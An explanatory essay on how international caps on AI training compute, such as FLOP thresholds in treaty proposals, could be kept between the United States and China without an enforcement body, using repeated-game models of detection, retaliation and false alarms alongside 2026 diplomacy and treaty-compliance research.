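# How Compute Governance Rules Can Be Kept Without an Enforcement Body

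## What compute rules say and who could enforce them

Compute governance means setting rules on the hardware that developers use to build and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" is the processing work that computer chips do, or the capacity to do it. AI systems also need data and algorithms, but *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) attributes much of the past decade's growth in AI capabilities to the rising amount of compute used in training. Compute is also easier to regulate, because people can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, while someone has to manufacture, ship and power each chip.

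Several governments have written compute rules for companies on their own territory. Rules between rival states are harder to enforce. An enforcement body is an authority that can compel a party to keep a rule, or punish the party for breaking it, without that party's consent. No such body has authority over the United States and China.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI chip is a processor designed to do thousands of calculations at once, where an ordinary processor does a handful. This suits AI training, which consists mostly of multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. To add up different kinds of chips, analysts commonly convert them into "H100-equivalents", based on the H100 chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022.

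Developers connect thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings with fast internal networks, heavy cooling and a large electricity supply. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, roughly the average use of 8,000 American homes. Many developers don't own a data centre and instead rent chips from a cloud provider and use them over a network, which is called remote access. The chips, their owner and their user may then each be in a different country and subject to different laws.

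A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. The chips calculate the model's prediction of, for example, the next word in a text, measure the error and slightly adjust the model's internal numbers, repeating this over trillions of words. Developers usually follow the main run with post-training, a set of shorter runs that improve particular skills. Using the finished model to answer questions is called inference. Training and inference can run on the same chips, so a count of chips alone does not show what their owner is using them for.

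### From chips to FLOP

Rules need a unit. The usual one is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of hardware. Four quantities connect the two:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, a million billion. Utilisation is the share of that peak speed which a real run achieves. It is well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips. Take 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

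10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Half as many chips would reach the same total in 180 days. A carefully written rule also has to specify which number format it counts, since an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule requires, limits or forbids something. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The cluster in the example would cross that threshold on its 29th day. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reporting above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both thresholds are total numbers of operations, which are easy to confuse with operations per second. Bernabei and colleagues give the European figure as operations per second, but reaching that speed would take ten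 billion H100s.

### Thresholds in treaty proposals

The European and American compute thresholds trigger paperwork and safety duties. Proposals for international agreements go further and would forbid some training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight of them. Four focus on verification, meaning how to gather and judge evidence on whether a party is keeping a rule, and don't specify a threshold. The other four do, and all date from 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

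The table gives their limits as Koopmanschap and Barten list them. The H100 column uses the formula above, at 40% utilisation.

| Proposal | Forbidden above (total FLOP) | H100s that reach this total in 90 days | Licensed or monitored above (total FLOP) | Forbidden above (FLOP per second) | Licensed or monitored above (hardware) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | about 320 | 10^22 | – | 16 H100s |
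| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | about 3,200 | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | about 320,000 | 10^25 | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | about 320,000 | 10^25 | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

Scher and colleagues add a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, to prevent anyone from pushing an existing model far beyond its original abilities.

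The strict limits differ by a factor of a thousand, which changes who is able to break them. At 10^27 FLOP, a violator needs some 320,000 chips drawing about 320 megawatts, which very few organisations can assemble. At 10^24, it needs 320 chips, which a university or a mid-sized company could obtain. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid training at the level where the EU begins to require extra documentation, and Scher and colleagues would forbid it at a tenth of that. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a low limit enables more actors to break the agreement, so enforcing it costs more. But a high limit protects nobody if dangerous abilities turn out to need less compute than its drafters assumed, and better algorithms keep lowering that amount. The disagreement is mainly about how much compute a dangerous system needs, which remains unsettled.

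An inspector can in principle establish the computing speed available for a run before it starts, because speed is a property of the installed hardware. The total compute a run uses becomes known only as the run proceeds, from records of the work. A cap on speed also sets a minimum time for reaching any total. If the cap of 10^19 FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path* refers to peak speed, it corresponds to 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Under Aguirre's cap, which is ten times higher, the same run would take about nine and a half months.

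### Stating, monitoring, judging, compelling

Koopmanschap and Barten divide an international agreement into its rules, the technical mechanisms that check compliance, and an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations. That institution both judges breaches and compels compliance, but these tasks need not go together, so it is clearer to separate four functions: stating a rule, monitoring what the parties do, deciding whether they broke the rule, and making them comply.

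Suppose two states agree to forbid training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Monitoring might show that 10,000 chips in one of them were heavily used for three months. That would be enough compute for a breach but would not prove one. The chips may have been answering customers' questions, or they may have carried out four separate runs, each below the limit. Better instruments reduce this uncertainty. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (Amodo, 2026) describes claims that equipment might one day check between rivals, such as that a set of chips is doing only inference or that a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has an interest in the idea, and the methods it describes are at the pilot stage. Even with perfect instruments, somebody has to judge whether four runs that feed into one model count as four or as one. The parties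 can leave that decision to a joint commission or an international agency, or each can judge for itself.

An arrangement can have all of this and still have no way to compel compliance. One example is the proposed "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. As Bernabei and colleagues describe it, the body would track chips around the world and check that developers use their compute as they declare, but governments would be responsible for acting on its findings. Even if the agency proved that a major power had broken the rules, that power could carry on. Setting up the agency would also be slow. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years between the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material in 1946 and the speech by President Eisenhower that opened serious talks, and four more before the IAEA's statute took effect.

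Shutting down the hardware still depends on the state where it is located. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that once all chips sit in monitored facilities, a complete shutdown is a reliable last resort, because the operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. The engineering is sound, but if the host state is itself the violator, its police decide who reaches the switch. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this problem aside. They do not cover how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement, or what should follow once someone detects a violation.

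Inside a country, a national agency can fine a company, order it to stop, and call on courts and police if it refuses. The weak point may be how the rule is stated rather than how it is enforced. In August 2026, US senators asked the Trump administration in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) to explain the process and standards it uses to decide that an advanced model is risky enough to restrict its development, release, export or continued deployment. The senators took the government's power to intervene for granted and wanted companies and their customers to know the rules.

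That power does not extend to foreign governments. Bernabei and colleagues conclude that a full international regime would need the endorsement of foreign companies and states, and they expected trouble even among allies. France's AI Commission had objected that Biden's order would reinforce American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere. A government can forbid its own firms to supply a foreign buyer. This may hurt the buyer badly, but the buyer's government has made no commitment and remains free to build or buy elsewhere.

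### Where the United States and China stand

The two countries with the strongest AI industries spent much of 2026 talking about AI, and the pressure to discuss limits came largely from developers. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately across the frontier, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Notebookcheck reported that both companies then backed the statement. In the terms used above, the signatories asked for the means to monitor and judge, so that a rule would be possible later, but did not ask anyone to stop.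 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had also talked with the White House about building such tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay that called on AI companies to slow the advance of their models. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said they agreed, but the US and Chinese governments did not. President Trump played down the calls the next day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Business Standard, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). On 14 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson criticised fear-mongering and confrontation and called for open and inclusive development of AI (quoted in Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

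The Chinese spokesperson rebuffed Amodei's proposal but did not explicitly reject a slowdown. The rebuff was partly due to the proposal's terms. Amodei wrote that global pacing would require cooperation with China, but in the same essay he urged Washington to keep restricting China's purchases of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to preserve the American lead. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. To Beijing, the offer looked like a limit that would bind China first. Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable, according to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*.

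Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington less than two weeks later. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that before the meeting Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. At the summit, the governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, saw no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole.

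Like a hotline between two capitals, an incident channel can be useful without any limit behind it, but it needs procedures on both sides. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said beforehand that he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation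 and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. This comes closer to a rule than anything in the September texts. It resembles the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is broader and much vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but gives no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. That Czech report also raises the question of whether a commander must approve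 each strike or only the operation as a whole. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. There is also no known provision for monitoring it or judging a breach.

The dialogue, the incident channel and the military understanding set no compute thresholds and don't limit data centres or training runs. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The compute limits in force between the two countries are American export controls, which China opposes. Under these controls, the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can obtain with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. On 16 November, three days before the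 Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department also moved to restrict Chinese customers' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

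## Mutual restraint as a repeated bargain

Nobody can force the United States or China to keep a compute cap, so each would keep one only as long as it expected breaking it to leave it worse off. The most direct loss would be the other side's restraint. If the United States discovered that China was secretly exceeding the cap, it would probably stop observing the cap too, and China would know this in advance.

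This reasoning dates back at least to 1961, when Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described arms control as an enlargement of military strategy (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). On this view, rivals can limit their weapons without trusting each other. The history of war gives the idea some support. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This shows that retaliation is common, but it does not prove that the fear of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating. A simple game helps show when it would be.

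### The monthly choice

Suppose two states agree to cap the size of training runs. Every month, each state either keeps the cap or secretly breaks it, without knowing what the other is doing. The table shows what one state gains that month, in arbitrary points.

| | The other keeps the cap | The other breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| This state keeps the cap | c = 3 (mutual restraint) | s = 0 (falling behind) |
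| This state breaks the cap | t = 5 (cheating) | d = 1 (open race) |

The point values come from *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984), a study of the Prisoner's Dilemma game. They are illustrative, because nobody has measured what a month of secret training is worth to a government.

If the game lasted a single month, each state would break the cap, because doing so earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other state keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if the other state breaks it. Both would then get 1 point, although both could have had 3. Axelrod explains that playing for a known number of months doesn't help. Both states would break the cap in the last month, because there is no future cooperation to protect. Knowing this, they would also break it in the month before, and so on back to the first month. Cooperation becomes possible when neither state knows which month will be the last.

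Each state must then weigh this month against all later ones. Let δ (delta) be the weight it gives to next month compared with this month, which is below 1 because governments are impatient and because an election or a new technology could make the agreement irrelevant. At δ = 0.95, a point due in a year counts for 0.54 points today. Permanent restraint is then worth c/(1 − δ) = 60 points, and a permanent race d/(1 − δ) = 20.

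In the simplest version of the game, if either state discovers a breach, both race from then on. This is harsher than "tit for tat", Anatol Rapoport's winning strategy in both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. But a permanent penalty makes the arithmetic easier, and milder ones can be added later.

### How fast the response has to be

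Suppose a cheat can count on L months before the other side responds. It collects t points a month during that time and d points a month afterwards, so cheating is worth:

t(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + d × δ^L/(1 − δ)

Keeping the cap is worth c/(1 − δ). Setting this against the value of cheating and rearranging shows that restraint pays when:

δ^L ≥ (t − c)/(t − d)

With the illustrative numbers, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.95^13 is 0.513 and 0.95^14 is 0.488, the agreement can hold if the delay between the start of a violation and the response is no more than about 13 months. If a state needs ten months to notice a secret training run and another five to settle the evidence and restart its own programme, the total delay of 15 months is too long.

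Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition for continuous time and shows that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce. An agreement's stability depends on the party with the weaker reason to keep it. Suppose one state gets 3.5 points a month from the cap and the other only 2.5. The second state has more to gain by cheating and less to lose, so the longest tolerable delay falls from 13 months to nine.

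### When discovery is a matter of chance

Real monitoring would not take a fixed time. Suppose instead that the other side has a chance p of catching a cheat each month. A month of cheating gains t − c, which is 2 points. If the other side catches it, the cheat gets d instead of c in every later month, a loss of δ(c − d)/(1 − δ), or 38 points. Restraint pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

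p ≥ (1 − δ)(t − c)/(δ(c − d))

Here that is 2/38, or about 5.3% a month. At this rate a cheat would go undiscovered for 19 months on average, so monitoring can deter violations even if it often misses them for a year or more. The average is longer than the 13 months above because the cheat could also be discovered in the first few weeks, when it would lose the most.

This assumes that each month brings a new, independent chance of discovery. That is plausible for leaks by staff or errors in shipping records. But if inspectors miss a well-disguised data centre in January, they will probably miss it in February too, and a cheat who has gone undetected for six months can reasonably feel safer. A realistic value for p also depends on what satellites, power records and chip counts can show.

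The results are sensitive to how much the parties care about the future:

| Weight on next month (δ) | Value today of 1 point in a year | Longest tolerable delay | Lowest sufficient chance of detection per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 68 months | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 13 months | 5.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.28 | 6 months | 11.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.07 | 3 months | 25.0% |

A government that expects the contest over AI to be settled within a year or two belongs near the bottom of the table. Such a government would need much better monitoring to keep it to a cap than a government that expects decades of rivalry.

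The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty was an easy case by this measure. Fearon notes that the United States and the Soviet Union could each readily detect the other's atmospheric nuclear tests and respond with tests of their own.

### A lead that outlasts discovery

The argument so far assumes that a cheat's advantage ends when the other side responds. In AI the advantage may last, because a state that has finished a forbidden training run keeps the model. Daley cautions that detecting a prohibited run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

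Suppose a party that cheats undetected for 12 months gains a lasting advantage, counted as a one-off prize on top of the monthly points. The chance of going undetected that long is (1 − p)^12. The table shows how large the prize must be before cheating for a year and then returning to compliance becomes the better choice. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of detection per month | Chance of staying hidden for 12 months | Prize that makes cheating pay |
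|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | None: cheating already pays slightly |
| 6% | 48% | About 8 points |
| 10% | 28% | About 69 points |
| 20% | 7% | About 605 points |

At a detection rate of 6% a month, the bargain looked stable without the prize, but a prize worth less than three months of mutual restraint is enough to break it. At 20%, the prize has to be worth ten times as much as the whole agreement to do so. Better detection helps a great deal, but no rate short of certainty can deter a state that values winning highly enough. An essay in Lawfare describes a widespread belief that the winner of the AI race will "rule the world", and argues that coming second could mean annihilation in a war.

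Fearon sees a similar problem in civil wars. A faction that breaks a power-sharing deal and seizes the state can weaken its opponents so badly that they can no longer retaliate. Repetition cannot protect an agreement if one successful violation makes later punishment impossible.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their study of AI chips that could prove how their owners have used them, model this kind of contest directly. In their game the first state to defect sets off a race that one side wins. They set the value of a kept agreement at 1 and the value of both losing and catastrophe at 0. Defecting is a bad bet when:

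value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × first defector's chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection could keep the chance well below this limit, since the other side would start racing before the defector was far ahead. But the result depends heavily on the value of winning. If that rises from 1.5 to 2, the limit falls to 56%, and a modest head start is enough to push the defector's chance above it.

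They acknowledge that equating defeat with catastrophe is unrealistic, because a state would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed. Correcting this makes defection more tempting. If defeat is worth 0.3, for instance, the limit falls from 74% to 68%. The agreement still holds, but it can withstand only a smaller head start by a defector.

### The side that expects to win

A state confident of winning has little reason to join a compute agreement. Daley makes this point about agreements that only require states to declare large training runs. If a lead in AI brings a durable and decisive advantage, the early warning from these declarations helps the side that is behind, so the leader would not want to take part.

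Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful. They suggest that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join, given plausible values for the other quantities. But with their example values it would not, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1. The leader would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the other side offered concessions that made the agreement about 8% more valuable to it. The dispute is therefore partly about how dangerous the leader thinks the race is. President Trump's response to the September calls for a slowdown suggests that he values winning highly and has little doubt about who will win.

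The main reply is that nobody can be sure a lead will last. Daley thinks a deal is most plausible when neither side can count on making a temporary lead permanent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives grounds for such doubt, calling the possible American lead in AI tests and safeguards "far from guaranteed" and noting how inventive Chinese researchers have been with far less computing power. That assessment concerns safety research, and a lead in the most capable models could be more or less secure.

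Doubt about keeping a lead encourages restraint only up to a point. Tingley studies bargaining between parties whose strength is changing. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a party that expects to decline may prefer a damaging conflict now. The more the declining party cares about the future, the stronger this temptation is. A leader that is unsure whether it will stay ahead has a reason to accept a cap, but one that is certain China will overtake it might race harder while it still can. The cap would have to protect that leader after it fell behind, which depends on whether China would still keep the agreement.

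### False alarms

Monitors also make mistakes. They might mistake a large scientific simulation for a training run, or chips delayed in transit for chips hidden in a secret data centre. Let f be the monthly chance of a false alarm when both states are keeping the cap. If every alarm leads to a permanent race and f is 2%, the agreement lasts 50 months on average and its value falls from 60 points to 49.

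It also becomes harder to deter cheating, because a state that behaves well may lose the agreement anyway. The required chance of detection becomes:

p ≥ f + (1 − δ + δf)(t − c)/(δ(c − d))

At f = 2%, this is 9.3% a month instead of 5.3%. An inspector who lowers the threshold for suspicion will catch more cheats but also accuse more innocent states, so greater sensitivity does not always make the agreement more stable.

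A temporary penalty works better than a permanent one if detection is good enough. Suppose p is 20%, f is 2%, and every alarm sends both states back to racing for a fixed period before they resume the cap. Eight months of racing is then enough to deter cheating, and the agreement is worth about 55 points, compared with 49 under the permanent penalty. The lasting prize from the previous example would change this calculation, because a state that gains a decisive lead does not need to wait for the penalty to end.

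Some breaches are real but unintended, and better sensors don't solve this problem. Lamberth and Scharre use the bombing of cities in the Second World War as an example. Germany and Britain initially held back, partly because each feared retaliation. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, Hitler launched the Blitz, and the restraint collapsed. Britain was right that bombs had fallen on London, but to keep the restraint in place it would also have needed to know whether Germany had meant to drop them there, and to believe the explanation. A company that exceeded a compute cap without its government's knowledge would create the same difficulty.

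### Whether the threat is believable

The threat to resume racing deters a state only if it expects the other to carry it out. In the table of payoffs, the victim has reason to do so, because once the other side has broken the cap, racing brings 1 point and continued restraint brings 0. But these payoffs assume that falling behind is worse than an open race. A government that believed a race would probably end in catastrophe for both states might prefer to fall behind. The game is then Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The threat does not deter a state that expects its rival to back down.

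Fear of the technology can thus give states a reason to want a cap, but it can also make them reluctant to punish a breach by racing. Aarne and Petrie's model leaves out this reluctance because it assumes that the other player always abandons the restrictions after detecting a defection. This is one reason a greater risk of catastrophe always makes the agreement more stable in their calculations.

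The victim of a breach may also be tempted to forgive it. After a breach, each state can expect 60 points if they restore the cap and only 20 if they race, so if the cheat apologises and proposes restoring the cap, the victim gains by accepting. The threat of a permanent race won't deter a cheat that expects this. One solution is to let the cheat back in on worse terms. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the cheat could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust. Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the suspension of access to each other's markets. The victim is more likely to impose such penalties because they harm it less than a race would.

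A state that has been cheated must also be able to race. If both states keep large numbers of unrestricted chips and only monitor how they are used, each can respond to cheating within days or weeks. But Aarne and Petrie point out that both sides could also turn all those chips to forbidden training at once if the agreement collapsed. Building the limits into the chips instead would make cheating harder, but a state that found a way around the limits could pull far ahead while its rival's chips were still locked.

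### More than two parties

Axelrod's analysis considers two players at a time. With more players, it is harder to punish only the cheat. If ten states keep a cap and one breaks it, the other nine can retaliate by racing, but this also ends the restraint among themselves. Each would rather let another state retaliate. Penalties aimed only at the violator, such as exclusion from trade, avoid this problem, but they still do some harm to the states that impose them.

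Reciprocity also requires a state to know who cheated and be able to respond. Oye (1985) calls these recognition and control capabilities in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. When compute can be accessed remotely, it is not always obvious who is responsible for a forbidden run. False alarms also become more likely as the number of parties grows. If each party has a 1% chance of setting one off in any month, the chance of a year without any is 79% with two parties and 30% with ten.

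Leaving other states out also makes the bargain harder to keep. Daley's example agreement includes only the United States and China, but he notes that a real one would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. Suppose outsiders continue to race and their progress reduces the value of mutual restraint from 3 points a month to 2, with the other payoffs unchanged. The longest tolerable delay falls from 13 months to 5, and the required chance of detection triples to about 16% a month.

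Lamberth and Scharre think arms control is easier when fewer countries have to agree, and they credit some of its success in the Cold War to needing the agreement of only two superpowers. Whether this is true of AI depends on how high the cap is, because a low cap would have to bind many more states than a high one.

### A long future makes bargaining harder

A high δ makes a cap easier to enforce. In the 1980s Axelrod, Robert Keohane and other theorists concluded that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, and that international institutions can help by making their dealings regular and improving the flow of information. Fearon accepts the point about enforcement, but adds that states must first agree on which deal to enforce. The longer they expect the deal to last, the more they gain by holding out for good terms.

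For compute, one possible cap would freeze each country's capacity at its present level and preserve an American lead. Another would give both countries equal capacity. Both governments might prefer either cap to a race and still disagree about which to adopt. Fearon models such a dispute as a war of attrition, in which each side bears the cost of having no agreement and waits for the other to give in. Unless one side concedes at once, the expected delay in his basic model is:

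(x − y) / (r × [1 + k₁ + k₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are how much one side values its better and worse deals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and k₁ and k₂ are the two sides' yearly costs of having no agreement. The discount rate r is low when the sides care a lot about the future. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 10% a year. The expected delay is then one year, and the sides have a 63% chance of settling within a year. If r falls to 5%, the expected delay doubles to two years and the chance of settling within a year drops to 39%. These figures are for the slowest outcome the model allows.

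Fearon finds this kind of reasoning in a June 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the resulting bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". He was willing to fund an arms race because he expected better terms later. The historian Matthew Evangelista argues instead that most American officials preferred an unrestricted arms race to any agreement they could conceivably reach with Moscow. If so, the two sides had no shared interest to bargain over. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because talks would stall in either case.

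Fearon acknowledges that the model allows only two possible deals, whereas real negotiators can settle on something in between. If they can make any offer and know each other's interests, in theory they should agree immediately. Long delays are still possible if they don't know how badly the other side needs a deal, because holding out is a way to show strength.

A shorter agreement would lower the stakes. Fearon shows that parties settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last for a limited time, which favours, say, a two-year cap over a permanent one. A fixed end date brings back Axelrod's unravelling problem, but Fearon considers this minor as long as the parties are unsure exactly when cooperation will end. A cap that renews automatically unless one side objects would preserve some of that uncertainty.

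States have little reason to bargain seriously if they expect that no agreement could be enforced. Fearon predicts that they will instead sign vague agreements, discuss how to improve monitoring, or not negotiate at all. The American and Chinese agreements of autumn 2026, with their dialogue, incident channel and loosely worded military understanding, fit this prediction, but they would also fit a situation in which each government is holding out for better terms. When states do sign treaties, they tend to choose commitments they already expect to be able to enforce, so a good record of compliance may partly reflect how little those treaties require.

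## Domestic law, reputation and the ability to comply

States have reasons to keep a compute cap besides fear of a rival's retaliation. Officials tend to follow rules once their government has adopted them, companies answer to regulators at home, and a state caught cheating may find it harder to make agreements later. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that such reasons explain most compliance with treaties and that deliberate cheating is rare. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states comply because most treaties they sign require little of them. Clear wording and competent agencies would secure most compliance with a compute agreement if Chayes and Chayes are right, but if Downs and colleagues are right, these might be enough for a reporting rule and not for a strict cap.

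### Routine, interest and honest failure

Governments don't have the staff to reassess each month whether every treaty is still worth keeping. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it routinely, and anyone who proposes an open violation has to persuade the others. The treaty probably suits many of them because their agencies helped shape it. Before the United States takes a position in arms control talks, for example, the State and Defense departments, the military chiefs, the CIA and others all give their views.

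Chayes and Chayes treat compliance as a useful starting assumption for people who design treaties. They doubt that anyone could prove that states generally comply, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They trace most breaches to vague wording, lack of capacity and the time it takes to change an economy.

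Chayes and Chayes's best-known example of vague wording is a dispute over a Soviet radar, which ended as a clear violation. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to place new early-warning radars only on the periphery of their territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Siberia, and said that it was for tracking objects in space. The United States stayed in the treaty, argued about the radar for years and linked progress on new agreements to the dispute. The Soviet Union finally admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes credit the persistent questioning, which eliminated one excuse after another. But the link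 to other agreements also put pressure on the Soviet Union, so the case does not prove that argument alone was enough.

A government's ability to comply would matter more for a compute cap than it did for the 1963 test ban. Only governments test nuclear weapons, and any government can refrain. A compute cap would be closer to a pollution treaty, in which a government promises to change what its companies do. Even strong states find this difficult. UN inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which both had export controls. Four years after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals was signed, only about half of its members had fully reported their annual consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to collect the figures.

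### Reputation

States also join and keep treaties because of how others will see them. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) notes that most members of the treaties on weapons of mass destruction never had such weapons. Some joined to be seen as responsible, others to gain trade or technical help.

Japan's decision on ivory in 1989 shows how concern for reputation can lead a country to comply. The members of the treaty on endangered species had voted to ban the ivory trade, but any member could legally opt out. Japan, a major buyer, chose not to, and the head of its environment agency said the country wanted to avoid isolation. Japan had also offered to host the next conference, and many people suggested that the other members would reject the offer if it opted out. But the United States had also hinted at trade sanctions, so reputation may not have been the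 only reason for Japan's decision.

The reputational penalty for breaking compute rules depends on whether others find out and how much the violator needs their goodwill. A small state that hosts data centres for foreign customers could lose its business after one scandal. A great power that expects a forbidden model to give it a decisive lead has less to fear from a loss of goodwill. Chayes and Chayes argue, however, that breaking a solemn promise provokes more hostility than the same act would if no promise had been made, and can damage cooperation on other matters for a long time. A government that also wants trade and security agreements with the rival it made the promise to would have to consider that damage.

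### Easy promises

Downs and colleagues explain their objection with a story about school orchestras. A school board member finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that those orchestras may have chosen easier music. Similarly, a treaty with high compliance and no penalties may simply be easy to keep. Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of compliance. The small number could mean that governments keep their commitments or that they avoid making inconvenient ones.

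Downs and colleagues call a treaty's difficulty its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and the weight on the next period is again 0.95. A threat of two periods of renewed protection sustains a 5% tariff cut. Deeper cuts require longer threats, and even the threat of a permanent trade war cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

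Downs and colleagues look for deep agreements that survived without enforcement and find few. The SALT II treaty of 1979 let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%, and most of the cuts in ozone-destroying emissions came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. The later treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles required large reductions. Downs and colleagues discount them because the Soviet system was collapsing, which makes it hard to know what Moscow would have done without the treaties. This argument is reasonable for the strategic treaty of 1991 but weaker for the intermediate-range treaty, signed in 1987.

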